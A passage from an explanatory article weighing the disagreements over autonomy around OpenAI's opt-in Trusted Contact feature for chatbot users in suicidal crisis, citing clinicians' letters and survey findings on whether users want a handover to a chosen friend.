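Some of these answers could change experts' views of the feature. If few people who felt like a burden enrolled even when OpenAI offered it at sign-up, Wilcox's proposal to offer it to everyone in advance would achieve less than she hopes. If enrolled volunteers wrote as openly as others, the privacy objection to Trusted Contact would be much weaker, though it would still apply to a system that people couldn't refuse.

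### Disagreements about autonomy

Evans praises the feature for preserving the user's choice, while Wilcox criticises the same design for leaving the responsibility with the user. Enrolment figures could show how many people the feature leaves out, but not how much responsibility a company has towards someone who was offered help and declined it.

That question is hardest when the company can see the danger. Before the launch, Futurism asked what OpenAI would do if its monitoring tools signalled that a user was in crisis but the user hadn't listed a contact. Under OpenAI's published rules, that person sees a crisis line, but no friend hears about it. People who put autonomy first can accept this as the price of a choice the user was free to make. People who put survival first will find it hard to accept, and proof that alerts save lives would only sharpen the disagreement. (A legal duty to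 alert someone would raise the same conflict.)

Whiteside's coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts wrote to OpenAI and other companies in 2025, urging them to direct users to trusted people and crisis lines while "avoiding carceral responses", those that rely on force or confinement. Alerting a chosen friend fits that request better than calling the police, as long as the friend doesn't call them. Freedenthal and 25 other mental health advocates signed an open letter, possibly the same one, so Whiteside's and Freedenthal's views may not be entirely independent.

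It is also unclear whose preferences should count most. The participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who had recently had suicidal thoughts were less keen on a handover than the other participants. Most of them were probably not in crisis when they filled in the questionnaire, which took about 20 minutes, so the distorted judgement that Whiteside describes in a crisis is not a strong reason to discount their reluctance. They were thinking fairly clearly about what they would want from a chatbot, and the members of Whiteside's focus groups wanted to choose their contacts in a similar state of mind.
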